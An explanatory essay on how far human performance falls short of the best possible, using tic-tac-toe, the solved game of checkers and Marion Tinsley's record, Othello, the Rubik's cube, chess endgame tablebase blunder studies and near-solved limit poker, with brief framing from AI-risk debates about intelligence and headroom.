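# How far human performance falls short of the best possible, from board games to senses, materials and computation

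## What headroom means and how it is measured

Headroom is the gap between a given performance on a task and the best possible one, by a stated measure. A chess champion, an eye, a tendon and a computer chip all have some headroom. It is often hard to say how much, because usually nobody has seen the best possible performance. A few tasks are simple enough that this difficulty doesn't arise.

Tic-tac-toe leaves no headroom above a competent human player. Two players take turns marking a grid of nine squares, and the first to fill a line of three wins. The game has only 765 different positions, counting rotations and reflections of the board as one. Anyone who learns to complete a line, block a line and prevent double threats will never lose. Since neither side can force a win, even a perfect program can only draw against a human who knows these basic strategies, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*,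 a page from an online encyclopedia of AI theory, points out.

Given time to check the working, a person can multiply two four-digit numbers mentally and get the right answer, so there is no headroom in accuracy on this task. There is enormous headroom in speed, because the person needs a minute or so and a computer can do billions of such sums in a second. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival, argues that people might have predicted the headroom in speed before anyone built a calculator, because humans can hold only a few digits in mind at once and holding digits doesn't seem an intrinsically hard problem.

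So whether humans are close to the limit at arithmetic depends on the measure. The same is true of contests. If two sides in a lawsuit both hire far better lawyers, each side argues its case far better than before, but neither gains anything. Grace notes that such zero-sum contests have a lot of headroom when measured by who can beat whom, but none when measured by how much there is to win.

The optimum is the best result that the rules, the available information or physical law allow. A domain is saturated when better play or thought no longer noticeably improves the result, and open when a large gain over the best human performance remains possible. Domains can saturate for different reasons. People have reached the optimum in tic-tac-toe. Designers can still make small improvements to forks, which are Grace's example, but the handle and prongs already supply nearly all the value (she puts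 it at 95%, as an illustration and not a measurement). Other tasks saturate because they are too hard. Weather is chaotic, for example, so a much better forecaster may predict only slightly further ahead than a good one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds the term rich domain, for a domain too large and irregular for us to search for its best strategies or to bound what anyone could achieve in it. Tic-tac-toe is not rich as an abstract game, but it is rich when played in a real room, because a player can then act on the outside world. In Arbital's example, the player could pay a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent. Yudkowsky thinks that almost all real-world domains are rich. Richness is about what we can know of a domain, so it is separate from openness, which is about what is left to gain. Arithmetic against the clock,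 for example, is open without being rich. A rich domain could also turn out to be saturated, though we might be unable to show it.

These distinctions matter to arguments about AI because many of those arguments assume that a more intelligent machine would get much better results. If most domains are saturated near the human level, greater intelligence would bring only slightly better products and plans, and stalemate wherever both sides can afford the same machine. Grace regards the amount of headroom in the domains that matter as an open question, though she guesses there is a lot. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an essay on the prospect of machines smarter than people, takes a firmer position, treating the human level as an accident of such things as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. That is a reason to expect abler minds to be possible, but it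 doesn't show whether the tasks those minds face would reward the extra ability. The same uncertainty affects the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further ability a machine gains by using its ability to improve itself. If the design of minds saturates early, those gains will shrink and the explosion will die out.

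### Yudkowsky's scale of relative ability

Yudkowsky also has a scale for comparing machines with people in a given domain. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* sets it out, using computer chess as the main example. The lower steps range from machines that can do nothing their operators cannot, through "par-human" machines that win some and lose some, to machines as good as exceptional humans. Above these, a machine is superhuman if it always wins, as chess programs did by 2006, and efficient if human advice no longer improves its play. Arbital dates efficient chess programs to around 2016, when human-machine teams were starting to lose to machines alone, but marks the date as needing a citation.

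A machine is "strongly superhuman" if the best possible performance is far above the human level and the machine does orders of magnitude better than humans, as in timed arithmetic. The term also applies if the domain is so rich that humans lack key generalizations about it and the machine's way of winning shocks them. A machine is optimal if nothing could do better. Arbital's example is computer checkers as of 2007, by which time researchers had proved the result of perfect play.

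The steps do not always come in this order. A program that plays tic-tac-toe optimally is not superhuman, because a trained person plays just as well. A program with odd weak spots might be strongly superhuman but not efficient, because it still makes moves that a human master can see are wrong. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky allows for the tic-tac-toe case by defining a superintelligence as a system that is either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in each cognitive domain.

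Optimality is on the scale even though it doesn't correspond to any particular level of results. Yudkowsky keeps it because we can rule out strongly superhuman performance only by knowing the absolute limits of performance. It isn't enough that the best humans have stopped improving or that nobody can think of a better method. An upper bound on performance is enough, even if nobody knows whether any player could reach it. For example, a score of 98% on an exam leaves at most two percentage points of headroom on that measure, because nobody can score above 100%.

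### Where a yardstick can come from

A proof of the best possible performance is the best yardstick for human performance. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing any number of matches from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise that player can win. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the middle column has a single one, so the first player can win by taking two matches from the pile of three, which makes the number of ones in every column even. With a rule like this, we can grade any player on any move. Westinghouse exhibited a machine that played Nim perfectly at the New York World's Fair of 1939–40.

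Most games have no such rule, but some decisions within them have an exact answer. Although nobody has solved chess as a whole, computers have worked out the result of every position with few enough pieces. A researcher can therefore compare what people played in those positions with what they should have played. This comparison is exact, but it covers only endgames and doesn't measure how badly the same people play the opening.

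Outside games, the optimum may come from physics or statistics. No eye can respond to less than one photon, and no method of calling fair coin tosses will be right more than half the time on average. These limits apply to any performer, including ones nobody has built, but some may be far out of reach of any real device. Headroom measured against them is therefore an upper bound.

A stronger player sets a minimum for headroom. If a chess engine (a program that plays chess) beats the world champion, the champion's headroom is at least as large as the gap between the two. It may be much larger, since the match doesn't measure how far the engine is from perfect play. The lack of a stronger player is weak evidence that the best humans are near the top. Before there were strong engines, the chess champion had no stronger opponent, but engines later played better.

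### Perfect play, and play that wins

Perfect play never worsens the result a position would have if neither side made a mistake. This assumes that every position has such a result. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) used game theory to explain why this holds for chess. The game involves no luck once the players have drawn colours, and both players can see everything, so in any position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each can force at least a draw.

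To find out which, we start at the end of the game and work backwards. In one invented ending, White has three possible moves, Black then has two replies, and the game is over.

| White's move | If Black replies well | If Black replies badly | Chance that this Black replies badly | White's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White loses | White wins | 90% | 0.90 |
| B | Draw | Draw | makes no difference | 0.50 |
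| C | Draw | White wins | 10% | 0.55 |

The last two columns are not needed yet. A perfect Black picks the reply that is worst for White, so A loses for White, and B and C each draw. White picks the best of these, so the position is a draw. Under this rule, called minimax, a player finds the minimum the opponent can hold them to after each possible move, then chooses the move with the largest minimum. In a longer game, one works back from the end, alternating between the two sides, until one reaches the position on the board. Shannon's example has three White moves with three replies to each and uses numerical estimates in place of final results. Black's best replies hold White to +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

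Chess has an optimum that the rule could find in principle, but nobody knows what it is because there are too many lines of play to check. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves. Over a game of 40 moves, that makes 10^120 lines of play. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

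The last two columns describe a particular Black player, who falls for the trap after move A nine times in ten but usually finds the right reply to C. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as half, White averages 0.90 with A, far more than with either of the perfect moves, even though A loses against a perfect opponent. "Best play" can therefore mean the play that secures the most against an opponent who makes no mistakes or the play that wins most against an opponent who does, and the two may call for different moves. The choice between the perfect moves, B and C, also matters, because only C gives Black a chance to go wrong.

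Real tic-tac-toe has the same feature. Every first move leads to a draw with perfect play. But if the first player starts in a corner, seven of the eight replies lose, while after a start in the centre only four do. A perfect player that ignored this would still never lose, but it would beat beginners less often than it could.

Shannon saw that distinctions which matter to ordinary players disappear under perfect play. For ordinary players, a queen ahead is an easy win and a pawn ahead may be a very difficult one, but to an unlimited intellect "a smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one". He wrote that two such players would look over the pieces for a moment, and then one would resign or they would agree a draw. A player can therefore make no errors by the exact standard and still score fewer points than possible against weak opponents. Conversely, a strong record against weak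 opponents may owe much to traps that are blunders by the exact standard.

### Units

When a physical limit sets the best possible performance, the natural measure of headroom is a ratio. A computer that uses a thousand times the minimum possible energy for an operation has a thousandfold headroom in energy.

Where exact answers exist, one can measure errors per decision, either by how often a choice makes the true result worse or by how much worse it makes the result on average. A low error rate can make a player seem closer to perfect than their match results do. Suppose a game is a draw with perfect play, and a player makes 40 moves, each with a 1% chance of a losing mistake. Against a perfect opponent, the player avoids any such mistake with probability 0.99^40, or about 67%, and so loses about one game in three.

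Match results have a standard unit of their own, the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. A player's expected score in a game, again with a draw as half a point, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A player rated 1600 who meets one rated 1800 has D = 200. Since 10^(200/400) is about 3.16, the expected score is 1/4.16, or 0.24. Over a hundred games the weaker player should collect about 24 points and the stronger about 76. The choice of 400 was partly a matter of convenience, according to the course notes in University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024). The US Chess Federation already sorted players into classes 200 points wide, and with 400 in the formula one class of difference gives the stronger player close to a round 75%. A gap of 400 points makes the stronger player ten times as likely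 to win, in the reading that *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* gives.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a rating has meaning only within the pool of players whose results produced it, and the scale doesn't show where perfect play lies. Draws also make rating differences smaller. The player in the example above, who loses a third of the games to a perfect opponent and draws the rest, scores about 0.33, so the perfect player would be rated only about 120 points higher. Among trained tic-tac-toe players, who always draw, every rating difference would shrink to zero.

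At the other extreme, ratings can't measure the gap when one player wins every game, because no finite difference in ratings gives an expected score of exactly 1. Organizers can instead start the stronger side with one piece fewer, or give the weaker side extra moves, and adjust this handicap until the results are even. The final handicap measures the gap in units that players of the game understand but that don't convert into those of other games.

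## Solved games: how close the best checkers player came to perfect play

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers, also called English draughts, is a draw with perfect play. People have played for the world title since the 1840s, so we can compare the record of very strong human players with a proven result. The strongest of them, Marion Tinsley, lost seven games in the last forty-five years of his life.

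Each side starts with twelve pieces on the dark squares of an 8 × 8 board. The pieces move diagonally forward and capture by jumping over enemy pieces. A piece that reaches the far row becomes a king and can also move backward. A player who can capture must do so, and a player with no pieces or no legal moves loses. These rules allow about 5 × 10^20 positions.

### How the proof works

The team worked from both ends of the game. Working backward from the end, a program started with one-piece positions, which are trivial wins for the side with the piece. It then solved all positions with two pieces, then three, and so on, applying the minimax rule to the results it already had. Positions it could not mark as won or lost were draws, since neither side could force a win. By 2005 the team had the exact value of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, compressed into 237 gigabytes.

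The team spent 1989 to 1996 computing the databases for positions with up to eight pieces, then stopped because the rest of the problem still looked too hard. When it started again in 2001, it repeated those seven years of work in a month on newer computers.

The other half of the proof followed lines of play from the opening position until they reached the databases. Because captures are compulsory, many lines soon get down to ten pieces. One program kept the tree of moves and chose which positions to settle next. Other programs, running on about fifty computers, tried to settle them. They first used Chinook, the team's checkers-playing program, for about 15 seconds per position. If that gave no proof, they ran a different search for another 100 seconds.

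The forward search could ignore most positions, as the first few moves illustrate. Black moves first and has seven possible opening moves. For one of them, 9–13 (a move from square 9 to square 13), the team examined all seven White replies and showed that Black can always get at least a draw. For each of Black's other six opening moves, the team only had to show that Black can't force a win, so it needed just one White reply that holds Black to a draw or less. It didn't have to determine whether Black would draw or lose after that reply, because 9–13 already guarantees Black at least a draw.

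The same shortcut applies at every later turn. If each player always has eight moves to choose from, there are 8^10, or about a billion, ways to play the next ten moves, counting both players' moves. In the best case, a search that uses the shortcut, called alpha-beta search, needs only about 8^5 of them, or 33,000. This allowed the team to prove the result from 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings. The forward search covered about 10^14 positions, or one in every five million possible positions.

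A calculation that runs for years on many machines can easily go wrong, so the team checked its results for consistency, and others independently verified some of the components. The result, a draw, also matched what grandmasters had expected for decades.

### Levels of solution

A program that follows the proof will never lose from the starting position. It may still miss a win after an opponent blunders, because the proof doesn't always contain the winning moves. Researchers call this kind of proof a weak solution.

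| Level | What researchers have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The result under perfect play, perhaps without any strategy that achieves it | Hex on large boards, a win for the first player |
| Weak | The result and a strategy that achieves it from the start of the game | Checkers |
| Semi-strong | Correct play in every position that can arise while at least one player makes no mistakes | Othello on a 6 × 6 board |
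| Strong | Correct play in every position that can arise from the start, whatever mistakes came before | Awari |
| Ultra-strong | A strategy that also improves the chances of doing better than the theoretical result against a fallible opponent | Nine Men's Morris |

Takizawa (2024) proposed the semi-strong level in *Semi-Strongly solved* because a weak solution guarantees too little once an opponent errs, while a strong one is usually too large to compute. In Connect Four, his semi-strong solution would cover about 9,000 times fewer positions than a published strong solution. When he tried to list every position for a strong solution of 6 × 6 Othello, he ran out of storage after four trillion.

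Grading every move in Tinsley's career would require something close to a strong solution of checkers. Schaeffer told IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007) that storing one would take about ten times the capacity of the largest supercomputers of the day. Comparing Tinsley with perfect play therefore means relying on his results and the few positions that someone has solved exactly.

### Tinsley's record

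In *Marion Tinsley: Human Perfection at Checkers?*, Schaeffer (1996) counts seven losses by Tinsley between 1950 and his death in 1995, over thousands of tournament, match, exhibition and casual games. Tinsley won every tournament he played in that period outright except the last, in which he tied for first with Chinook and the grandmaster Don Lafferty. He once complained that human opponents bored him because most of them played only for a draw.

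Two of the seven losses came in a match against Chinook in London in August 1992, which Tinsley won with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. They played again in Boston two years later. After six games, all draws, Tinsley resigned the match because of his health. Doctors diagnosed him with cancer a week later.

A player who starts from a drawn position and loses must have made at least one losing mistake. In *One Jump Ahead*, a set of slides written when the proof was nearly complete, Schaeffer concludes, "Even Tinsley occasionally made a mistake." Tinsley's seven losses give only a minimum count of his mistakes, because some mistakes go unpunished and others turn a win into a draw. The slides record one mistake of the second kind, a win that Tinsley missed in game 7 in London.

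Schaeffer's essay says little about particular errors. Tinsley told him that he just "knew" the right move, and Schaeffer adds that he was rarely wrong. In old age, according to the essay, Tinsley won only as many games as he needed and sometimes let won positions end in draws because winning them took too much effort. Each of those draws counts as an error by the exact standard, even though Tinsley may have known he was giving up a win. The Chinook team's account of the London match, University of Alberta's *Chinook vs. Tinsley*, also describes him as "rarely making mistakes". Both descriptions are judgements by people who watched him closely rather than counts of his errors.

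The best evidence of how far ahead Tinsley could see is a game from a 1990 exhibition match. Schaeffer had just played Chinook's tenth move when Tinsley told him he would regret it. Chinook was searching about twenty moves deep and rated its own position as better, but it lost. Tinsley wrote afterwards that he had seen the end of the game by move 11. Chinook would have had to search sixty moves deep to find that its tenth move lost.

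Tinsley's results look a little better than his play because of Chinook's mistakes. Of his four wins in London, one came when the machine forfeited a drawn position, and another followed from an error in its stored openings. The Chinook team was one win behind going into the last game, so it gambled and lost.

Tinsley and Chinook played 67 games across five reported meetings between 1990 and 1994. Tinsley won five, lost two and drew sixty. If he had lost to a perfect opponent at the same rate and drawn the rest, he would have scored about 0.485 a game, which in the Elo formula puts the perfect player only ten points higher. The true gap was probably larger, because the Chinook of those years was far from perfect. It was weak in the openings in 1992, and the team later found errors in the endgame databases it had used. But even a gap several times as large would be small. After Tinsley's death,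 the American Checker Federation rated Chinook 80 points above the best living human, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.61 for the program.

Consistent with this, the Chinook team's tests showed diminishing returns from deeper search, and by 1994 the team thought that faster computers would add little to the program's play. Checkers therefore looks close to saturated when measured by results between top players.

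Checkers experts have misjudged even positions they studied at length. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes one, known as the 100-year position, which an 1800 article called a win for White. Players argued about it for a century, sometimes in analyses hundreds of moves long, until a 1900 paper convinced them that White does win. In 1997 Lafferty asked Schaeffer to confirm this, and Chinook's database showed in a split second that the position was a draw. Lafferty then found that dozens of experts had missed an error on the third move of the accepted analysis.

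The team found other errors when it checked a large collection of published opening play before the Boston match. It corrected several hundred positions, mostly endings in which human analysts had missed a saving draw. But when it later compared the main lines of its proof with human analysis, it found only unimportant errors in the human work. Checkers players seem to have understood the openings they played most often very well, and the endings they reached less often less well.

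### Why tournaments impose the opening moves

A player can avoid losing by memorising safe lines and never leaving them. Ketchum's *Checkers the Handy Manual* describes experts who had memorised thousands of variations. Two such players who both want safety may repeat the same game many times. James Wyllie and Robert Martins played one game 21 times in their 40-game match of 1863, according to *Checkers*, a guide from the world draughts federation (FMJD).

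Organisers responded by no longer letting players choose the opening, as computer chess organisers do today. Scotland adopted a two-move restriction in 1890, which fixes each side's first move and, by Ketchum's count, gives 47 openings. The United States adopted a three-move restriction in 1934. Players draw an opening at random from an accepted list and play two games with it, swapping sides after the first. The world title match of June 2025 still used this format, as the games in Pask (2025), *Presenting the games of the 33rd 3-Move World Championship Checkers Match*, show.

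The restriction stopped the repetition, but it is less clear how much it reduced draws. Two prominent players in Dunedin, New Zealand, once prepared for it by playing every possible White reply to three of Black's first moves. They drew only 19 of 42 games. The newspaper columnist who printed the scores doubted that two such experts could produce so many wins from the usual book openings.

Among world title contenders, draws remained the normal result. In 1900 Richard Jordan and Charles Barker drew 36 of 40 games in a match that a newspaper reported as *Championship of the World*. Tinsley and Chinook drew 33 of 39 in London with imposed openings, and Chinook and Lafferty drew 31 of 32 in January 1995. The players differ too much for these figures to isolate the effect of imposing openings. But the figures show that the best players could draw from openings they hadn't chosen, so they didn't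 rely only on their favourite lines to avoid losing.

Imposed openings also complicate the argument about Tinsley's losses, because a random opening might already be lost for one side. In the published proof, one of the 19 openings (12–16, 24–19, 9–13) is a loss for Black and seven are draws. For the other eleven, the team showed only that Black cannot win, which was enough for the proof. Organisers try to leave lost openings off the accepted list, but the proof doesn't confirm their judgement for most of the list. A loss from an imposed opening is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the loser made a mistake.

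### Draws that one side can easily lose

In Nine Men's Morris, two players take turns placing nine stones each on a board of 24 points, then slide them along its lines. A player who gets three stones in a row forms a mill and removes one of the opponent's stones. Ralph Gasser showed that the game is a draw with perfect play, and researchers have since found a strong solution.

A program that uses only this solution is a poor competitor. Gévay and Danner (2014), in *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris*, report that it often draws, even against novices. All drawn positions have the same value in its database, so it tends to move into positions where one small mistake would lose it the game. It never makes that mistake, but its opponent has the easier position and can make small mistakes without losing.

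Gévay and Danner therefore ranked the draws. They classified endings by how many stones each side has left, and worked out which kind each drawn position leads to under best play. They rated each kind by how many of its positions are wins and how many are losses. Their program aims for the draws that are hardest for its opponent to hold. One such draw is six stones against three, and human opponents heading for it usually made a losing mistake before reaching it.

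On a public games website, this program won 18 of 36 games against players with the site's "master" title, while the program with the plain strong solution won 11 of 47. The title isn't equivalent to a world championship, and the two programs may have faced different players. However, Gévay and Danner got a similar result in matches of at least 200 games against an ordinary search program. Against that opponent's weakest setting, the new program won 57% of its games and the plain one won 17%. Against the strongest setting, they won 25% and 12%.

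Neither program ever loses a drawn position, so they differ only in how hard they make the game for an opponent.

Chinook's programmers had done something similar for checkers before the Boston match, by making the program prefer draws in which the opponent could go wrong. In April 1994 Chinook played twelve games against Derek Oldbury, who held the official world title after Tinsley gave it up, winning three and drawing nine. In all three wins, the program had already evaluated the game as a draw before Oldbury made a losing mistake.

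An early move got Tinsley into the same kind of trouble in the second game in Boston. He later said he could find only losing moves, except for one that offered some hope. He played it, and it was the only move that saved the game. If the position was a draw throughout, his early move wasn't an error by the exact standard, but a weaker player would probably have lost. The six draws in Boston therefore show only that neither Tinsley nor the 1994 version of Chinook made a mistake that the other turned into a win, not that they were equally strong.

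### Othello and Rubik's cube

In Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any enemy discs caught in a line between two of their own. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. The game has about 10^28 positions, far more than checkers. Takizawa (2023) claimed in *Othello is Solved* to have weakly solved it as a draw.

Takizawa also avoided having to solve most positions. Ten moves into the game, 50 squares are still empty and about three million positions are possible, counting mirror images and rotations as one. He used Edax, a strong Othello program, to predict the result of each. He then selected 2,587 positions that would prove the starting position was a draw if his predictions for them were all right. To check those predictions, he used a modified version of Edax to search 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares to the end of the game. The computers examined about 1.5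 × 10^18 positions and confirmed all 2,587 predictions.

The claim has had less scrutiny than the checkers proof. Computational Complexity (2023), a blog on theoretical computer science, cautioned that nobody had yet refereed or independently verified the work. A Japanese explanatory article, *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024), repeated the warning the following March. In *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), a forum thread started by the user ernest, another user worried that the modified program might skip lines that a proof has to cover. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, replied that it already turns off such shortcuts when solving a position to the end. He then read Takizawa's changes and approved them. His review supports the method but didn't involve repeating the 1.5 billion searches. Takizawa released his code and data, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the whole calculation.

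Human Othello experts had also predicted that perfect play would end in a draw, though they could not play perfectly themselves. In 1997 the program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami.

Rubik's cube is easier to assess because there is no opponent. In 2010 Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba, Morley Davidson and John Dethridge proved that every position can be solved in at most 20 moves, counting a half turn as one move. Only the hardest positions need 20, and most need 17 or 18. In fewest-moves contests, people have an hour to find the shortest solution they can for a given position, without a computer. Sebastiano Tronto found a 16-move solution in 2019. The best averages over three attempts are around 20 moves, so the top human solvers use two or three more moves than necessary on a typical position.

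A program can find the shortest solution to the Rubik's Cube position a contestant faced, so we can measure exactly how far each attempt fell short. The checkers proof doesn't allow this for each of Tinsley's moves. It establishes the best result he could have guaranteed against a perfect opponent, and his record suggests that he nearly always achieved it. It doesn't show how many wins he missed, or how many more games a player better at setting traps would have won against the same human opponents. Databases make it possible to grade each move in checkers positions with ten pieces or fewer, and tablebases do the same for chess endgames.

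## Errors counted against exact answers in chess endgames, poker and route planning

A tablebase gives the exact result of every chess position with few pieces. Programmers build one by working backward from the end of the game, as the Chinook team did for checkers. For the ending of king and queen against king, a program lists every legal arrangement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It marks each checkmate as lost for the player to move. Then it goes through the list repeatedly, marking a position as won if at least one move leads to a position marked lost for the opponent, and as lost if every legal move leads to a position marked won for the opponent. When a pass adds no new marks, the remaining positions are draws. A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller tables first.

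To grade a move, one looks up the positions before and after it in a tablebase. Suppose White has a won position with twenty legal moves, of which twelve keep the win and eight allow a draw. Only the eight count as errors, however natural they look. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan applied this test to millions of human moves. They call a move a blunder if it worsens the result the player could have forced, from a win to a draw or a loss, or from a draw to a loss. They chose tablebases over engines because an engine may score two moves differently even when both lead to the same result.

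Chess starts with 32 pieces, but Anderson and colleagues used tables only for positions with six or fewer, including the kings. Seven-piece tables existed but took up more than a hundred terabytes. Better compression has since reduced them to under twenty.

### Blunders in 25 million positions

The amateur games came from the Free Internet Chess Server, where the researchers concentrated on games with three minutes per player. They left out lost positions, since a player who is already losing can't make the result worse. This left 24.6 million positions from the amateur games and another 880,000 from about a million international tournament games between very strong players.

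Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017) published a longer version of the study under the same title. In both sets of games, the blunder rate falls smoothly as ratings rise, then flattens among the highest-rated players. Amateurs with ten seconds left for the rest of the game blundered in about 5% to 7.5% of positions, depending on their rating. With almost no time left, they blundered in close to 11% of positions at every rating, so skill helped less under extreme time pressure.

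At those rates, the stronger player would get through twenty such decisions without a blunder about 36% of the time, and the weaker player about 21%.

The difficulty of the position mattered more than either skill or time. The researchers measured it by the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they call the blunder potential. In the example with twenty moves, it is 8/20, or 0.4. A player who chose moves at random would blunder at exactly this rate. Real players do much better, and a simple model fits their results fairly well. It assumes that a player is *c* times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. If β is the blunder potential, the expected blunder rate is

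blunder rate = β / (*c* − (*c* − 1)β).

The best-fitting *c* is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. With five sound moves and five blunders available, an amateur's sound moves have a combined weight of 75 and the blunders 5, so the expected blunder rate is 5/80. The table gives the formula's rounded results for three levels of difficulty.

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Random mover | Amateurs | Tournament players |
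|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 38% | 8.3% |

Part of the difference between the last two columns comes from time pressure rather than skill, because the amateurs were playing three-minute games. The researchers did not know how much time the tournament players had left.

Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, a 0.2 increase in blunder potential raised the error rate more than a 600-point advantage in rating lowered it. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Extra time made little difference by comparison. Players rated 1200 with five to eight seconds left blundered less often at a potential of 0.4 than players rated 1800 with about fifty seconds left did at 0.8.

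The researchers also tried to predict blunders from each kind of information. They took a sample in which half the moves were blunders, so a guess would be right 50% of the time. Blunder potential alone gave 73% accuracy, and adding further measures of difficulty raised this to 75%. The two players' ratings gave only 55%, and the time left gave 53%. Adding ratings and time to the measures of difficulty didn't improve the prediction.

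Skill still matters in chess, but a single move is weak evidence of it, because even weak players find most of the easy moves and strong players miss some of the hard ones. A player rated 1800 will still beat one rated 1200 almost every time, since small differences accumulate over many moves. Ratings were also more useful for predicting blunders among people who had faced exactly the same position. For 25 common positions with at least 500 blunders each, rating alone predicted whether a player would blunder with 62% accuracy.

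In a few common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. The researchers checked whether the stronger players were moving too fast, but the pattern remained among players who took longer than usual and had at least ten seconds left. The players also could not have been giving up the win for a later advantage, because a forced win was already the best possible result. The researchers compare the pattern to a stage in learning English when children who used to say "spoke" start saying "speaked" because they have learned a rule.

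Players blundered on about 4% of the moves they played almost instantly and over 8% of those that took more than three seconds, probably because they spend more time on positions they find hard. Chess players can also partly recognise hard positions when they aren't playing them. In an online quiz, 720 participants were shown pairs of positions and asked to pick the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time. The researchers' model scored 79%, but it had the advantage of using tablebase data on how many of the available moves were blunders.

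The study shows that even the best players could improve in endings that look simple, but its error count misses some weak play. As in the first solution of Nine Men's Morris, all moves that keep a draw count as equal, even if some make the game much harder for the opponent. A position also counts as a win in the tablebase whether or not the player knows how to finish the game.

### Walter Browne and the queen against the rook

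In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a king and queen against a king and rook. His opponent, a program by Ken Thompson of Bell Labs, used a tablebase to find the longest defence. Players had regarded this ending as a routine win for the queen. With perfect play, the side with the queen needs at most 31 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had 19 moves to spare.

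Browne failed to win the first game in time. The program often moved its rook away from its king, which textbooks had advised defenders not to do. Browne studied the ending, tried again, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

Browne could have failed in the first game without making a blunder as Anderson and colleagues define it. A move that lengthens the win from 25 moves to 28 still leaves a won position, and the game becomes a draw only when such delays accumulate. Measuring this kind of error requires counting the moves lost. In his successful attempt, Browne started from a position that could be won in 31 moves and took 19 more than necessary. This comparison is exact, but it covers only one player in one ending.

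Engines can be tested in the same way if they have to play without looking up the answers. In 2021 Rejwana Haque, Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller checked the moves of Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, against tablebases for positions with few pieces. The network made errors when it chose moves without looking ahead. Searching through possible continuations removed most of these errors, but some remained when the search was small. An engine can be far stronger than any human over a whole game and still make mistakes in solved endgames.

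### Exploitability

In a tablebase position, each move is right or wrong. This isn't true in games with hidden information, because a player who always does the same thing in the same situation becomes predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no single throw is a mistake, and a player can only go wrong in how often they use each one.

If a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent's best reply is always to throw paper, which wins 40% of games, loses 30% and draws the rest. If the winner of each game gains one point and the loser loses one, the opponent gains 0.1 points a game on average. A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses on average to the opponent best suited to beat it, so this player's exploitability is 0.1. It would be 1 for a player who always throws rock, and 0 for one who chooses at random with equal chances,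 because no opponent can gain anything on average against that strategy.

An unexploitable player may still win much less than possible. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random only breaks even against someone who always throws rock, while a player who always throws paper wins every game. In poker, however, an unexploitable strategy does gain from many mistakes. An opponent who folds a hand that should have stayed in gives up money even if the other player doesn't try to exploit the habit.

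### A poker game that is almost solved

Heads-up limit hold'em is a form of poker for two players in which the rules fix the size of each bet. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer reveals five shared cards over four rounds of betting. Players see different cards, so a solver can't just work backward from the end as in chess. The best way to play a strong hand depends on how the player plays weak ones, because the opponent can't tell which they have.

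Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced in 2015 that they had essentially solved this game. Their program, Cepheus, learned by playing against itself and adding up its regrets, meaning how many more points each alternative move would have scored. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who throws rock against paper loses one point. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won, so the player adds a regret of 1 to paper and 2 to scissors, and next time throws paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. After many rounds, the average of all these strategies approaches one that nobody can exploit. Cepheus kept such a record for every situation a poker player can face. There are more than 10^13 of these, even if situations that differ only by a swap of suits are counted as one, and the calculation took 4,800 processor cores more than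 two months.

Bowling's team then calculated that a perfectly chosen opponent could win, on average, 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the finished strategy. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. If it is $10, the loss is about a cent a hand. A player who folded every hand would lose an average of 750 thousandths, because the player's forced bet alternates between half a big blind and a whole one.

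The remaining error is so small that a lifetime of play would not reliably reveal it. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years will play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand typically varies by about five big blinds, so even with the best possible counter-strategy, this person would have about a 6% chance of being behind at the end. The team used this lifetime test as its standard for calling the game essentially solved. It also proved that the dealer, who acts last in most rounds, has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

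We know much less about how exploitable poker professionals are. Calculating this requires knowing how often a player would fold, call or raise with every hand in every situation, and no person can supply that. Match results give only a minimum, since the opponent best suited to exploit the player would win at least as much as the actual one did.

In 2008, Polaris, an earlier Alberta program, narrowly beat a team of professionals at limit hold'em in Las Vegas. Polaris was far more exploitable than Cepheus, so the result is weak evidence of how the professionals compared with perfect play.

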